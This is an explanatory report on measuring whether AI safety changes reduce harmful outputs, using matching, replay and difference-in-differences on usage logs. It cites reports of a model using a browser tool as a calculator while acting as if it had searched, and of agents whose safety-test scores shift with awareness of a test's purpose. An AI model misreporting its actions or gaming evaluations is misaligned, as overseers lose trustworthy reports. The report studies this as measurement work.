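# Estimating the effect of a safety change from usage logs: propensity score matching and coarsened exact matching as covariates grow

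## Why raw rates in usage logs mislead, and what matching does about it

Matching is a family of statistical methods for estimating the effect of an intervention that was not assigned at random. The analyst takes the cases that received the intervention, looks for otherwise similar cases that did not, and compares the outcomes of the two groups. Researchers have used matching since the 1940s, but *Matching Methods for Causal Inference* (Stuart, 2010) dates the theory only to the 1970s. The methods have since spread through economics, epidemiology, medicine and political science.

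Companies that run AI models now face the same kind of problem when they want to know whether a safety change reduced harmful outputs. A safety change is any alteration to a deployed model meant to make it safer, such as a new model version, a filter, a revised system prompt (the standing instructions that come before the user's text) or a routing rule that sends some conversations to a different model. To measure its effect, the developer relies on usage logs, which are records of real conversations with the model and their metadata, and a judge, which is a model or classifier that labels each logged output as harmful or not. Conversations served with the safety change are the treated conversations, and those served without it are the control conversations.

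Subtracting one group's rate of harmful outputs from the other's can mislead because safety changes tend to be applied to riskier conversations. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that a router would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. An OpenAI help page describes additional checks on some requests about cybersecurity or biology, which are applied depending on the request and the account's recent activity. Under rules like these, the treated conversations would have produced more harm than the rest even if the safety change had no effect.

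Developers avoid this problem by running the old and new models on a fixed set of test prompts, but they choose those prompts for their difficulty. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) warns that the error rates in its own tests do not represent average production traffic. Learning what happened to real users therefore requires usage logs.

### A constructed example

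The numbers below are invented. Suppose the developer can sort prompts into low-risk and high-risk before the safety change acts on them, and that the change applies mostly to high-risk prompts.

| Prompts | Treated conversations | Harmful outputs | Rate | Control conversations | Harmful outputs | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | 2,000 | 10 | 0.5% | 8,000 | 80 | 1.0% |
| High-risk | 8,000 | 320 | 4.0% | 2,000 | 160 | 8.0% |
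| All | 10,000 | 330 | 3.3% | 10,000 | 240 | 2.4% |

The treated rate is half the control rate among both low-risk and high-risk prompts. But the overall rate in the bottom row is higher for treated conversations, 3.3% against 2.4%, so looking only at that row would suggest that the safety change made things worse. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox. It happens here because four fifths of the treated conversations began with a high-risk prompt, against one fifth of the control conversations, and high-risk prompts produce more harm with or without the safety change.

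The repair is to give the control conversations the same mix of prompts as the treated ones. Each low-risk control conversation counts for a quarter of a conversation (2,000 divided by 8,000) and each high-risk one counts for four (8,000 divided by 2,000). The reweighted control rate is then

0.2 × 1.0% + 0.8 × 8.0% = 6.6%

and the estimated effect of the safety change is 3.3% − 6.6%, a fall of 3.3 percentage points. Put in conversations, the 10,000 treated ones produced 330 harmful outputs where the control rates would lead us to expect 660.

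The estimate now depends heavily on the 2,000 high-risk control conversations, which are a fifth of the control group but carry four fifths of its weight. If we treat conversations as independent, the standard error of the estimate is about half a percentage point, and nearly all of that comes from these 2,000. The fall is clear enough here, but it would be much less clear if the control group had only 50 high-risk conversations.

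Comparisons across time have the same problem. OpenAI estimated that an update to its GPT-5 model cut the rate of undesired responses in challenging mental-health conversations by 65% in production traffic, relative to the version of mid-August 2025. If those conversations became milder or more severe between the two versions, part of the measured change is due to that shift rather than to the update. OpenAI cautioned that its estimates of how common such conversations are could change materially as users' behavior changes. The mix of conversations would have to shift a lot to explain away a 65% fall, but we can't tell from the raw figure alone how much of the fall the update caused.

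### What the reweighted figure estimates

Statisticians describe the problem by giving each conversation two potential outcomes. Y(1) is the outcome if the model serves the conversation with the safety change, and Y(0) is the outcome without it. Each is 1 for a harmful output and 0 otherwise. The effect on a single conversation is Y(1) − Y(0), which nobody can observe because each conversation happens only once, either with the change or without it. Rosenbaum and Rubin (1983), in *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies*, therefore call the estimation of causal effects, "in a sense", a missing-data problem. Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, apply the same notation to language models, where the "treatment" may be a prompt template or a routing decision and the outcome may be a safety metric.

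Write T = 1 for a treated conversation. The quantity that the example estimates is the effect on the treated, or ATT:

ATT = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | T = 1]

In words, it is the average difference that the safety change made for the conversations that had it. The logs record Y(1) for every treated conversation, but the analyst must use the control group to estimate the rate of harm those conversations would have had without the change.

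The raw comparison goes wrong because it borrows carelessly. It equals the ATT plus the gap between the two groups that would have existed anyway:

raw difference = ATT + (E[Y(0) | T = 1] − E[Y(0) | T = 0])

In the example, this becomes 0.9 = −3.3 + 4.2, where the 4.2 points are confounding. A covariate is any characteristic of a conversation or user that was fixed before the safety change could affect it. A confounder, such as prompt risk, is a covariate that influences both who gets the change and how likely a harmful output is. Frauen and colleagues describe a similar problem outside safety, in which a router sends harder queries to the larger model, so a naive comparison of the logs makes that model look worse.

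The estimated effect depends on which conversations it is averaged over. If the safety change had also covered the control conversations, which have a milder mix, it would have lowered their rate from 2.4% to 1.2%, a fall of only 1.2 points. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, write the average effect over everybody as the two groups' effects weighted by the groups' shares, which comes to 2.25 points here. None of these figures is more correct than the others, but a developer asking whether the change worked where it was applied should use the 3.3-point figure, and one deciding whether to extend it to the rest of the traffic should use the 1.2-point figure.

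### What has to be true

Reweighting gives the right answer only under assumptions, and in usage logs each of the three standard ones can fail in ordinary ways.

The most demanding assumption is that there are no unmeasured confounders given the covariates. Among conversations with the same covariate values, which ones got the safety change must be unrelated to how they would have turned out with or without it. (For the effect on the treated, this only needs to hold for Y(0).) In the example, the 8,000 treated high-risk prompts must have been as dangerous, on average, as the 2,000 control ones. If the routing rule picked out the worst of the high-risk prompts, and 10% of these would have produced harm without the change, then the true fall in the harm rate is 4.9 points and the estimate is too small. If the change was instead a setting that cautious users switch on, and only 4% of their high-risk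 prompts would have produced harm without it, then the true fall is 0.1 points. The logged counts would be the same in all of these cases.

How plausible the assumption is depends on who or what assigns the treatment. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, study logs in which users choose the model themselves, and they doubt that the recorded context is enough to justify the assumption. A reader who likes concise prose may pick a model known for it and also rate its summaries more kindly. A programmer's familiarity with a codebase may affect both which assistant they choose and whether its patch works. The logs may not record either trait. Jin and Syrgkanis therefore avoid the assumption. They prove that a small randomised experiment, together with a simulator that reruns each model on stored contexts, is enough to recover how well each model would do, given some further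 conditions such as single-round conversations. They use the observational log only afterwards, to reduce estimation error.

For a developer who can run even a small experiment, that is a strong argument for running one. Randomisation makes the groups differ only by chance on every trait, recorded or not, which no matching method can guarantee. But Jin and Syrgkanis also concede that such experiments are costly and disrupt users, and a developer studying a change it has already fully rolled out cannot run one retroactively. It has to rely on the covariates it recorded, but two things help. An automated rule, unlike a user, assigns the safety change based on signals the developer can record, so in principle the log can hold everything that drove the assignment. Stuart also points out that matching on recorded covariates evens out unrecorded ones to the extent that the two are correlated, so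 only the part of a hidden trait unrelated to anything recorded can still bias the estimate. For routing, Frauen and colleagues list it as an open question whether the prompt and logged context are enough.

Overlap, also called positivity, is the condition that every kind of conversation studied could have been either treated or control. Formally, the probability of treatment given the covariates lies strictly between 0 and 1. In the example, it is 0.2 for low-risk prompts and 0.8 for high-risk ones, so overlap holds. It would fail if every high-risk prompt went to the safer model. The logs would then have no control rate for high-risk prompts, which is 8.0% in the example, and the 6.6% could not be calculated from them without guessing that rate. *A First Course in Causal Inference*, a 2023 textbook, raises the more basic worry that, where treatment was certain or impossible, it is hard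 even to make sense of the outcome that did not happen.

Estimating the effect on the treated requires a somewhat weaker assumption. As D'Amour and colleagues note, it requires only that no kind of conversation was certain to get the safety change. Prompts that never get the change don't harm the estimate, because we are only estimating the change's effect on conversations that got it.

Rosenbaum and Rubin called treatment assignment "strongly ignorable" when both of these conditions hold. They also assumed no interference between units, which here means that one conversation's outcome does not depend on whether another conversation was treated. This assumption can fail when units compete for resources, as in their example, or when schoolchildren mix with one another, as in Stuart's.

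One conversation with a chatbot can affect another through the user. A user who meets a refusal may open a new conversation and rephrase the request, and if that conversation is in the control group, the safety change has altered a control outcome. The system can also carry effects between conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier safety-relevant context that the model can draw on in a later conversation when there is a serious concern. This is a problem for an analyst who counts each conversation as a separate unit, because what happened in one can change the reply in the next.

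### From two strata to many covariates

Real prompts differ in more than a single yes-or-no measure of risk. Topic, language, the length of the conversation so far, the user's past flags and the type of account may all affect both whether a conversation gets the safety change and how likely harm is. Matching extends the example to many such covariates by comparing treated conversations with control conversations that resemble them on all the covariates together.

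An analyst could instead fit a regression that predicts harm from the covariates and the treatment. Stuart considers regression and matching complementary and best used together, but gives reasons to match first. When the groups differ greatly, regression extrapolates, and the adjustment can increase the bias if the true relationship is even moderately nonlinear. The usual regression diagnostics do not reveal this lack of overlap, but an analyst who is matching sees it immediately when a conversation has no match. Analysts also match without looking at the outcomes, which makes it harder for them to steer the result, knowingly or not, toward the answer they hoped for.

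This report covers two matching methods. The first, propensity score matching (PSM), grew out of a 1983 paper in which Rosenbaum and Rubin defined the propensity score as the probability of treatment given the covariates. They proved that treated and control units with the same score have the same distribution of those covariates. The analyst estimates the score for every conversation and pairs treated conversations with control conversations whose scores are nearly equal.

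*Causal Inference without Balance Checking* (Iacus, King and Porro, 2012) presents coarsened exact matching (CEM), a more recent method, as a way to limit in advance how different the matched groups may be. The analyst sorts each covariate into bins and compares only conversations that fall in the same bin on every covariate.

The example has one covariate with two values, so the two methods give the same result. All low-risk prompts have a score of 0.2 and all high-risk prompts have a score of 0.8, so matching on the score is the same as matching on risk, and both methods give a fall of 3.3 points. The methods start to differ as covariates are added, because two conversations can then have the same score but little else in common.

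Adjusting for more covariates usually makes the assumption of no unmeasured confounding more plausible, though some covariates add bias. But D'Amour and colleagues point out that as the set of covariates grows richer, it comes closer to predicting perfectly, for at least some groups, who was treated. Where it does, there is nobody left to compare them with. Iacus and colleagues observe that in most real applications, a set of covariates rich enough to make the assumption plausible leaves too few units that match exactly. Stuart cites a 1947 example in which the sociologist Chapin began with 671 treated and 523 control subjects and found only 23 pairs that matched exactly on six categorical covariates.

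Usage logs are much larger than that, which helps, but the conversations that matter most for safety are rare. OpenAI initially estimated that about 0.01% of messages show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. At that rate, a million logged messages would contain around a hundred of them, before the analyst matches on anything.

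## Setting up the comparison in the logs

A developer that has not finished releasing a safety change may not need matching. It can keep a small share of randomly chosen users on the old version and compare their rate of harmful outputs with everyone else's. This randomised holdout would remove the 4.2 points of confounding in the constructed example, apart from chance differences.

A holdout is difficult partly because it has to be large. If the change halves harm from 0.10% to 0.05% of conversations, each group needs about 47,000 conversations to give the developer an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the usual 5% significance level. A holdout also leaves some users exposed to harm that the developer thinks it can prevent. That is a serious objection to withholding a filter on suicide instructions, but a weaker one to withholding a change that might also make the model refuse ordinary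 requests, since nobody yet knows which version serves users better.

### Staged rollouts and replay

If the developer releases the change region by region, the regions still waiting can show what would have happened without it. The usual method is difference-in-differences, which subtracts the trend in the waiting region from the trend in the region that got the change. Suppose harm falls from 0.10% to 0.06% in the first region and from 0.02% to 0.01% in the waiting one. The estimate is

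(0.06 − 0.10) − (0.01 − 0.02) = −0.03 percentage points.

The calculation allows for permanent differences between the regions, but it assumes that harm would have changed by the same amount in both without the safety change. When outcomes are rare, it matters a lot whether that amount is measured in percentage points or as a proportion. Harm in the waiting region fell by 0.01 percentage points, which was half its earlier level. If harm in the first region would also have halved without the safety change, it would have reached 0.05%, and the observed 0.06% would mean that the safety change made things slightly worse. Several months of earlier data can show whether harm in the two regions usually changes by the same number of points or by the same proportion. Placebo tests, which look for an effect where none should exist, are another check.

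Replay does not need a comparison group of users. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at OpenAI used replay to forecast harm before a release. The team took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a model awaiting release write the next reply, which a judge then labeled. A developer can use the same procedure after a release. Running the prompts of the treated conversations through the version without the safety change gives a direct estimate of Y(0), the outcome that the logs lack. Both versions answer the same prompts, so the mix of prompts cannot differ between them.

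Williams and colleagues tested replay on 20 kinds of misbehavior across several releases in the GPT-5 series. When the production rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. On the narrower set of categories that OpenAI also tests with deliberately difficult prompts, replay was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts. Forecasts of the rates themselves were less precise, with a median error of a factor of 1.5 according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). For GPT-5.4, replay did no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same.

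An error of that size would obscure a 20% fall in harm if the developer compared replayed outputs with logged ones. The study's worst error concerned "calculator hacking", the team's name for a model using its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. Replay put the rate for GPT-5.4 at 1.7 per 100,000 replies. Its predecessor's rate in production was 11.0, so comparing the two would have suggested a fall of about 85%. GPT-5.4's actual rate in production was 35.2, roughly three times its predecessor's. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the replay environment and the real product. A developer should therefore replay both versions in the same environment, so that errors common to both may cancel.

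Replay covers only the next reply, so it misses users who reword a refused request and succeed later. Williams and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns in preliminary experiments. That is somewhat reassuring about overall rates, but less so about a safety change that works by refusing, since much of the outcome then depends on how the user reacts. Replaying later turns from the logs does not solve this either, because the version that served the conversation has already shaped those turns.

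The method also requires that the old version is still available and that the logs can be reused. The OpenAI study used only conversations from users who allow their data to improve the models, and it excluded Temporary Chats, enterprise and API traffic, and conversations with attachments. Public logs can be used instead, but the estimates are less accurate. On 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 on recent production data. For agents, which act through tools, files and websites must also be reproduced as they were at the time. Williams and colleagues used another model to simulate the tools' responses. When that model had the original conversation, the code from that time and other records, a separate model asked to identify the real run chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the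 50% expected from guessing.

Running both versions on a fixed set of test prompts is easier than comparing them in usage logs, but behavior in tests can differ from behavior in use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) reports that all six models it compared as agents did worse in safety tests than in comparable production situations. Telling an agent only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose substantially raised or lowered its success, depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. If a new version identifies a test's purpose better than the old one did, it can score higher without behaving any better in production.

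Matching is for the remaining cases, where the developer has already released the change without keeping a holdout, and either cannot replay the old version or cares about what happens over a whole conversation. Whether matching can work in these cases depends on how the change reached users.

### How the change reached traffic

The simplest approach is to release the change to everyone at once. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) describes one such release, an October 3, 2025 update to ChatGPT's default model that was meant to improve its handling of distress. Conversations after the release date form the treated group, and earlier ones are the controls. Overlap fails completely if the analyst includes the date as a covariate. Leaving the date out restores overlap, but the analyst must then assume that, without the update, two conversations with the same covariates would have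 been equally likely to go wrong in September and in October.

That is a strong assumption. Williams and colleagues tracked weekly rates of misbehavior and found that the rate for a typical category varied more within the life of one model than it changed between one model and the next. The change of model mattered more only for the categories with the largest swings. Some of the movement came from revisions to system prompts and other adjustments rather than from users, but those would distort a before-and-after comparison just as much. A narrow window around the release limits the drift. Computing the same before-and-after difference for several dates on which nothing was released shows how large a difference ordinary drift produces.

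Releasing the change by region or account tier provides treated and control conversations from the same period, which removes confounding by calendar time but introduces confounding by region or tier. If all paying users have the change and no free users do, the analyst cannot match on payment and must assume that paying and free users who send similar prompts carry the same risk. Age can cause the same problem. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will give under-18s less practical information about weapons. Once such a rule covers every under-18 account, the only control conversations from the same period belong to adults. The developer would do better to compare teenagers with adults using difference-in-differences than to match them.

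Opt-in settings have the opposite weakness. Families choose whether to turn on the parental controls that OpenAI announced for ChatGPT in September 2025, so the treated accounts are self-selected. The analyst can probably find similar accounts without the controls, so overlap is good. But a family may turn the controls on because it is unusually careful, or because something has already gone wrong, and the log may not show either reason. Even the direction of the resulting bias is hard to guess. A partial remedy is to take the comparison conversations from families that adopted the setting a few months later, using only conversations from before they adopted it, since these families also chose to opt in.

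The last common route is a router, which chooses a model for each query. In the example from Frauen and colleagues, harder queries may go to the larger model. The covariates X are the query and its context, the treatment A is the model chosen, and the outcome Y measures usefulness, such as a preference score minus a penalty for delay. The developer wants to estimate E[Y(a)], the average outcome if the router had sent every query to model a.

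For a safety change, the outcome Y is whether the output is harmful. The router uses a score that predicts risk, and the effect on the treated is the average effect over only the conversations it sent to the safer model.

Matching cannot work if the router uses a strict threshold. Suppose it sends every request with a risk score of 0.8 or more to the safer model and none below it. Requests with the same score then always go to the same model. Matching only on topic, language and account age would produce plenty of pairs, but in each pair the treated request would score at least 0.8 and the control request less than 0.8, so they would differ in risk score, the covariate that matters most.

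Regression discontinuity compares requests just above and just below the threshold. A request that scores 0.81 is hardly riskier than one that scores 0.79, yet they go to different models. The analyst fits the harm rate against the score separately on each side and takes the difference between the two fits at 0.8. If the fitted rate is 5.0% just below the threshold and 2.6% just above it, the safer model cut the harm rate by 2.4 percentage points there. The result applies only to requests near the threshold and may not hold for those that score 0.99. It also requires that nothing else changes at 0.8 and that users cannot adjust their requests to score just below it, which people trying to get around a filter might learn to do.

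A developer that controls the router can avoid the problem in advance. For example, it could send requests scoring between 0.7 and 0.9 to the safer model with probability one half, which creates a small randomised experiment near the threshold. Past changes to the threshold also help. If the threshold was 0.9 in March and 0.8 in April, requests scoring 0.85 appear in both groups, though in different months.

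### Choosing the unit, the treatment and the covariates

The natural unit of comparison is the conversation, but some safety changes act on individual messages. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that its safety routing works message by message and that a switch to another model is temporary (quoted in Willison, 2025). One conversation can therefore contain replies from both models.

Counting a conversation as treated if the router ever acted on it would bias the comparison. If the router acts on 1% of messages at random, it acts at least once in 2% of two-message conversations and in 33% of forty-message ones. Long conversations also have more chances to produce a harmful reply, so the treated group would look worse even if the safer model had no effect. The analyst can prevent this by starting follow-up at the same point in both groups, such as the first message that the risk classifier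 marks as sensitive. A conversation is treated if the safer model answers that message and a control if the usual model does. The outcome is harm in the next reply, or within the next five, counted the same way in both groups. Williams and colleagues similarly sample single user messages, keep the conversation up to that point, and judge only the reply that follows.

The definition of the treatment has to match what changed. Around the time of its October 2025 update, OpenAI also expanded access to crisis hotlines, rerouted sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, and added reminders to take breaks. Comparing traffic from before and after these changes estimates their combined effect, and if they all arrived together, no choice of covariates will separate the effect of the model update from the rest. The log should record which model, filter and system prompt was used for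 each reply, because an analyst working from release dates alone may misclassify conversations during a gradual release.

Covariates must predate the change, so the analyst cannot use anything from later turns, including the final length of the conversation. This rule is easy to break by accident. Suppose the treated and control groups each have 10,000 conversations, half from casual users and half from persistent ones. Without the change, everyone continues past the first reply, and 8% of persistent users and no casual users get a harmful output, for an overall rate of 4%. With the change, the first reply is a refusal. The casual users leave, but the persistent ones all stay, and 6% of them get a harmful output. The overall treated rate is 3%, so the change cut harm by one percentage point.

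Suppose the analyst matches on whether the conversation continued past the first reply. The treated conversations that continued all come from persistent users and have a harm rate of 6%, while the control conversations that continued come from all users and have a harm rate of 4%. The change then appears to raise harm by two percentage points, because the analyst matched on something the change affected.

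Other covariates can include later information in less obvious ways. A topic label is safe if a classifier assigned it from the user's first message, but not if the classifier read the whole conversation, because the label then depends partly on the model's replies. A count of the user's flags over the past 30 days is safe on the day of release. Three weeks later, it mostly covers a period when the change was already affecting what the user did and what got flagged. The analyst can freeze such histories at the release date, but users who joined afterwards will then have no history.

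### Users who come back, retry or leave

One user may have many conversations, and these resemble one another. Ten conversations in which the same user keeps asking for the same forbidden thing contain much less information than ten from ten different users. Standard errors calculated as if the conversations were independent will be too small.

If every user contributes m conversations and the correlation between two conversations by the same user is ρ, the variance of an average grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten conversations per user and a correlation of 0.2, the variance grows by a factor of 2.8 and the standard error by its square root, about 1.7. In the constructed example, this would raise the standard error from half a percentage point to almost 0.9. The fall of 3.3 points would still be distinguishable from chance, but a fall of one point would not.

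Clustered standard errors make this correction without assuming equal numbers of conversations or a single correlation. For a rate p̂ estimated from n conversations, the clustered variance is approximately

(1/n²) × Σᵤ (Σᵢ (Yᵢ − p̂))²

where the inner sum adds up the deviations of one user's conversations and the outer sum runs over users. The deviations of a user who repeatedly gets harmful outputs add together before the squaring, so that user counts heavily. If the developer assigned the change to whole regions, the clusters should be regions instead, and a comparison of four regions has something closer to four observations than to four million.

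Clustering requires knowing which conversations came from the same person, and privacy measures can remove that information. Williams and colleagues stripped account identifiers from their data before analysis and calculated the error bars on their rates as if the sampled replies were independent. This assumption probably matters little for a sparse sample from a very large user base, where few people appear twice. It would matter much more in a log of every high-risk conversation, since a small group of users may produce a large share of them. A scrambled user code that cannot be traced back to an account would allow clustering without identifying anyone.

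Retries affect the estimate. Suppose a user wants instructions that the model should not give. The old version supplies them in the first conversation, while the new version refuses in three separate conversations and supplies them in the fourth. The rate of harmful outputs per conversation falls from one in one to one in four, a 75% reduction, but the user gets the instructions in both cases. An analyst who suspects that users are retrying should count harm per user over a fixed period, such as a week from the first risky request, as well as per conversation.

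Some users respond to the change by leaving the platform, which lowers the harm recorded in the logs even if they find the same thing elsewhere. Their departure also makes later traffic milder, so the rate of harmful outputs can keep falling for months with no further change to the model. The developer can guard against this by choosing the group of users before the release and following all of them, including those who leave. Departed users contribute no further harmful outputs on the platform, but the developer should report how many left alongside the estimate, because a fall in harm that comes mostly from departures is not the intended result.

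### What errors by the judge do to the estimate

Everything so far has taken the judge's labels as correct. With rare harms, even a good judge can hide most of a real improvement. Suppose the true rate falls from 0.10% to 0.05%, and the judge catches 90% of harmful outputs (its sensitivity) while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless ones (its false-positive rate). The rates that it reports are

before: 0.9 × 0.10% + 0.01 × 99.90% = 1.089%

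after: 0.9 × 0.05% + 0.01 × 99.95% = 1.045%

Harm has halved, but the reported rate has fallen by only about 4% because nearly all the flags are false alarms, which the safety change doesn't affect. A holdout would now need about 840,000 conversations per group, compared with 47,000 if the labels were perfect.

OpenAI acknowledges the problem in a footnote to its October 2025 post, comparing it to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. To catch a useful share of the unsafe conversations, the company has to accept some false positives. The human ratings it uses as a standard are also uncertain, since the clinicians who rated responses agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

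If the analyst knows the error rates, simple algebra recovers the truth:

true rate = (reported rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

For the first period this gives (1.089 − 1) / 0.89, or 0.10%, which is correct. But when harm is rare, a small error in the assumed false-positive rate can greatly change the result. If the analyst assumes a false-positive rate of 1.05% rather than 1%, the corrected rate for the second period is below zero.

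Having people check the outputs the judge flagged is safer. If reviewers correctly reject the false alarms, the confirmed rates are 0.090% and 0.045%, which again show the halving even though the judge still misses a tenth of the harm in each period. A million conversations would produce about 10,000 flags, so reviewers will usually have to check a random sample. They should not know which version wrote each output. They also need to read some unflagged outputs to find out whether the judge misses more harm from one version than from the other.

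A judge whose error rates differ between the versions is worse than one that is equally inaccurate on both. In the example, equal error rates shrink the measured effect but don't change its direction. Suppose instead that the safety change leaves the true rate at 0.10%, but the new version's style leads the judge to flag 0.9% of its harmless outputs rather than 1%. The reported rate falls from 1.089% to 0.989%, a 9% drop, which is more than twice the drop reported for a real halving. If the judge instead flags 1.1% of the new version's harmless outputs, a real halving appears as a 5% rise.

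Such differences are likely, because a safety change often alters the style of replies as well as their content. A refusal may repeat the dangerous request, and a careful answer may run longer. Frauen and colleagues list known biases of language-model judges, including a preference for long answers and for the judge's own outputs. They also point out that adding more machine labels does not help, since it only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. The remedy they describe uses a small sample labeled by people to estimate the judge's bias and subtract it from the result based on many machine labels. For a before-and-after comparison, that sample has to include outputs from both versions.

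The judge must also stay the same throughout. Williams and colleagues fixed their judge's instructions before release and applied them to both the replays and production traffic. But the same instructions can work differently on different models. For some of the misbehavior they track, such as knowingly stating false facts, the judge relies on the model's written reasoning. If a new version writes down less of its reasoning, the judge will catch less of this misbehavior, which will then seem to decline.

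### Published before-and-after figures

OpenAI published three such comparisons for production traffic in October 2025. It estimated that undesired responses fell by 65% in mental-health conversations, as already mentioned, by 65% in conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by about 80% in those involving emotional reliance on the model. All three estimates use the same baseline, and the post describes no adjustment for the mix of traffic. The mental-health estimate compares only "challenging" mental-health conversations, which works like matching on a single covariate. This removes the effect of a change in how common such conversations are, but not of a change in how severe they are. OpenAI attributes the self-harm reduction to both the improved model and additional safeguards, so that figure estimates their combined effect.

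The same post also reports automated tests on fixed sets of difficult conversations, which help check the direction of these effects. The share of responses that fell short dropped from 73% to 8% for mental health, from 23% to 9% for self-harm, and from 50% to 3% for emotional reliance. Shifts in traffic cannot explain these drops, because the developer chose the conversations. Together with the production estimates, the tests are strong evidence that the update had some effect, but they do not establish how large it was for real users. The post also includes clinicians' ratings that show reductions of 39% to 52%, but those compare the new model with the older GPT-4o, so they are not comparable with the 65%.

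Williams and colleagues published the most detailed figures, which cover production traffic for four successive models in the GPT-5 series. Their table gives the number of harmful outputs per 100,000 replies, as labeled by a judge built on GPT-5.

| Category | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 69.4 | 53.0 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 32.0 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
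| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 31.0 | 23.6 | 13.2 | 11.4 |
| Violence | 7.7 | 11.3 | 11.4 | 13.7 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 2.4 | 9.4 | 7.2 | 12.3 |
| Self-harm | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Extremism | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 4.6 |

These are raw rates with no adjustment for traffic mix, and they cover periods ranging from three months for GPT-5 to two weeks in March 2026 for GPT-5.4. Comparing the rates in a row as a measure of the models' safety would repeat the mistake in the constructed example.

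The first row shows how large that mistake could be. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, the rate of disallowed sexual content rose by two thirds in production but fell by a third in the replays, from 56.2 to 37.8. Williams and colleagues rightly score this as a failed forecast, but it may still have been a good estimate of how the new model changed the rate on a given set of prompts. When GPT-5.2 later served as the baseline for GPT-5.4, its own replayed rate was 100.3. The most likely reason is that the 37.8 came from prompts sent to GPT-5.1 and the 100.3 from prompts sent to GPT-5.2. If so, the same model produced almost three times as much of this content because the conversations had changed, though changes in the replay setup may account for some of the gap. Someone who saw only the production rates would conclude that GPT-5.2 was worse than GPT-5.1 on sexual content, when it may well have been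 better.

OpenAI has since used replay to compare other models. In its September 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks produced about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol had received. Using logged tasks solves much of the traffic-mix problem, but these tasks come from OpenAI's own staff, whose requests may differ from the public's. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) still lists deployment simulation among the company's methods.

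Other recently published numbers cannot support any comparison. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no baseline for that count. More referrals could mean more dangerous users, better detection or a lower bar for referring someone. OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027, according to Constantin. Outsiders could evaluate a safety change from it only if it gave the number of conversations behind each count, broken down by type and risk, and said whether the judge had changed since the previous report.

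## How to match on the propensity score

The propensity score is the probability of treatment given the covariates:

e(X) = P(T = 1 | X)

X stands for all the recorded covariates. Conversations with the same score can differ on every covariate, but comparing them still removes the confounding the covariates cause. Rosenbaum and Rubin proved this with a short argument.

### Why one number is enough

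Take all the conversations with a score of 0.8. Some are long and some are short, but each had an 80% chance of getting the safety change, because that is what the score means. Within this group, knowing a conversation's covariates doesn't help anyone guess whether it got the change. The treated and control conversations in the group must therefore have the same mix of covariates, apart from chance. In symbols,

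P(T = 1 | X, e(X)) = P(T = 1 | X) = e(X)

P(T = 1 | e(X)) = E[P(T = 1 | X) | e(X)] = e(X)

The two probabilities are equal, so T is independent of X once we know the score. This is called the balancing property.

The analyst also needs the treated and control conversations to be alike in Y(0), the outcome without the change. Suppose there are no unmeasured confounders given X, so that P(T = 1 | X, Y(0)) is just e(X). Averaging over all the conversations that share a score and a value of Y(0) gives

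P(T = 1 | Y(0), e(X)) = E[P(T = 1 | X, Y(0)) | Y(0), e(X)] = e(X)

which does not depend on Y(0). If treatment is unconfounded given all the covariates, it is also unconfounded given the score alone. At each score, then, the harm rate of the control conversations shows what the treated ones would have done without the change. The proof adds no protection against a confounder missing from X.

The gain is largest when there are many covariates. P covariates with only two categories each define 2^P combinations, and most of these will not contain both treated and control units. Rosenbaum and Rubin compared 1,515 heart patients who had either surgery or drug treatment, using 74 covariates. Two categories for each covariate would have made about 2 × 10²² combinations. They divided the patients into five equal groups by estimated score. The median F statistic, which measures how much the surgery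 and drug patients differed on a covariate, fell from 10.9 to 0.2. This was better balance than expected from random assignment within the five groups.

No summary of the covariates coarser than the propensity score has the balancing property, but any finer one does. An analyst can therefore match exactly on language and then on the score within each language, which is useful for estimating the effect in each language separately.

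### Unlike conversations with equal scores

Suppose the log in the constructed example from the start has no label for risk but records each prompt's topic and length. The high-risk prompts are long ones about cybersecurity, which often contain code, and short ones expressing distress.

| Prompts | Treated | Control | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, long | 4,000 | 1,000 | 0.8 |
| Distress, short | 4,000 | 1,000 | 0.8 |
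| Cybersecurity, short | 1,000 | 4,000 | 0.2 |
| Distress, long | 1,000 | 4,000 | 0.2 |

Matching on the score might pair a treated conversation that opens with 200 lines of network code with a control conversation that opens with "I can't do this anymore", because both have a score of 0.8. They differ in topic and length and might lead to very different harms, so the pair is useless as a comparison of two individual conversations.

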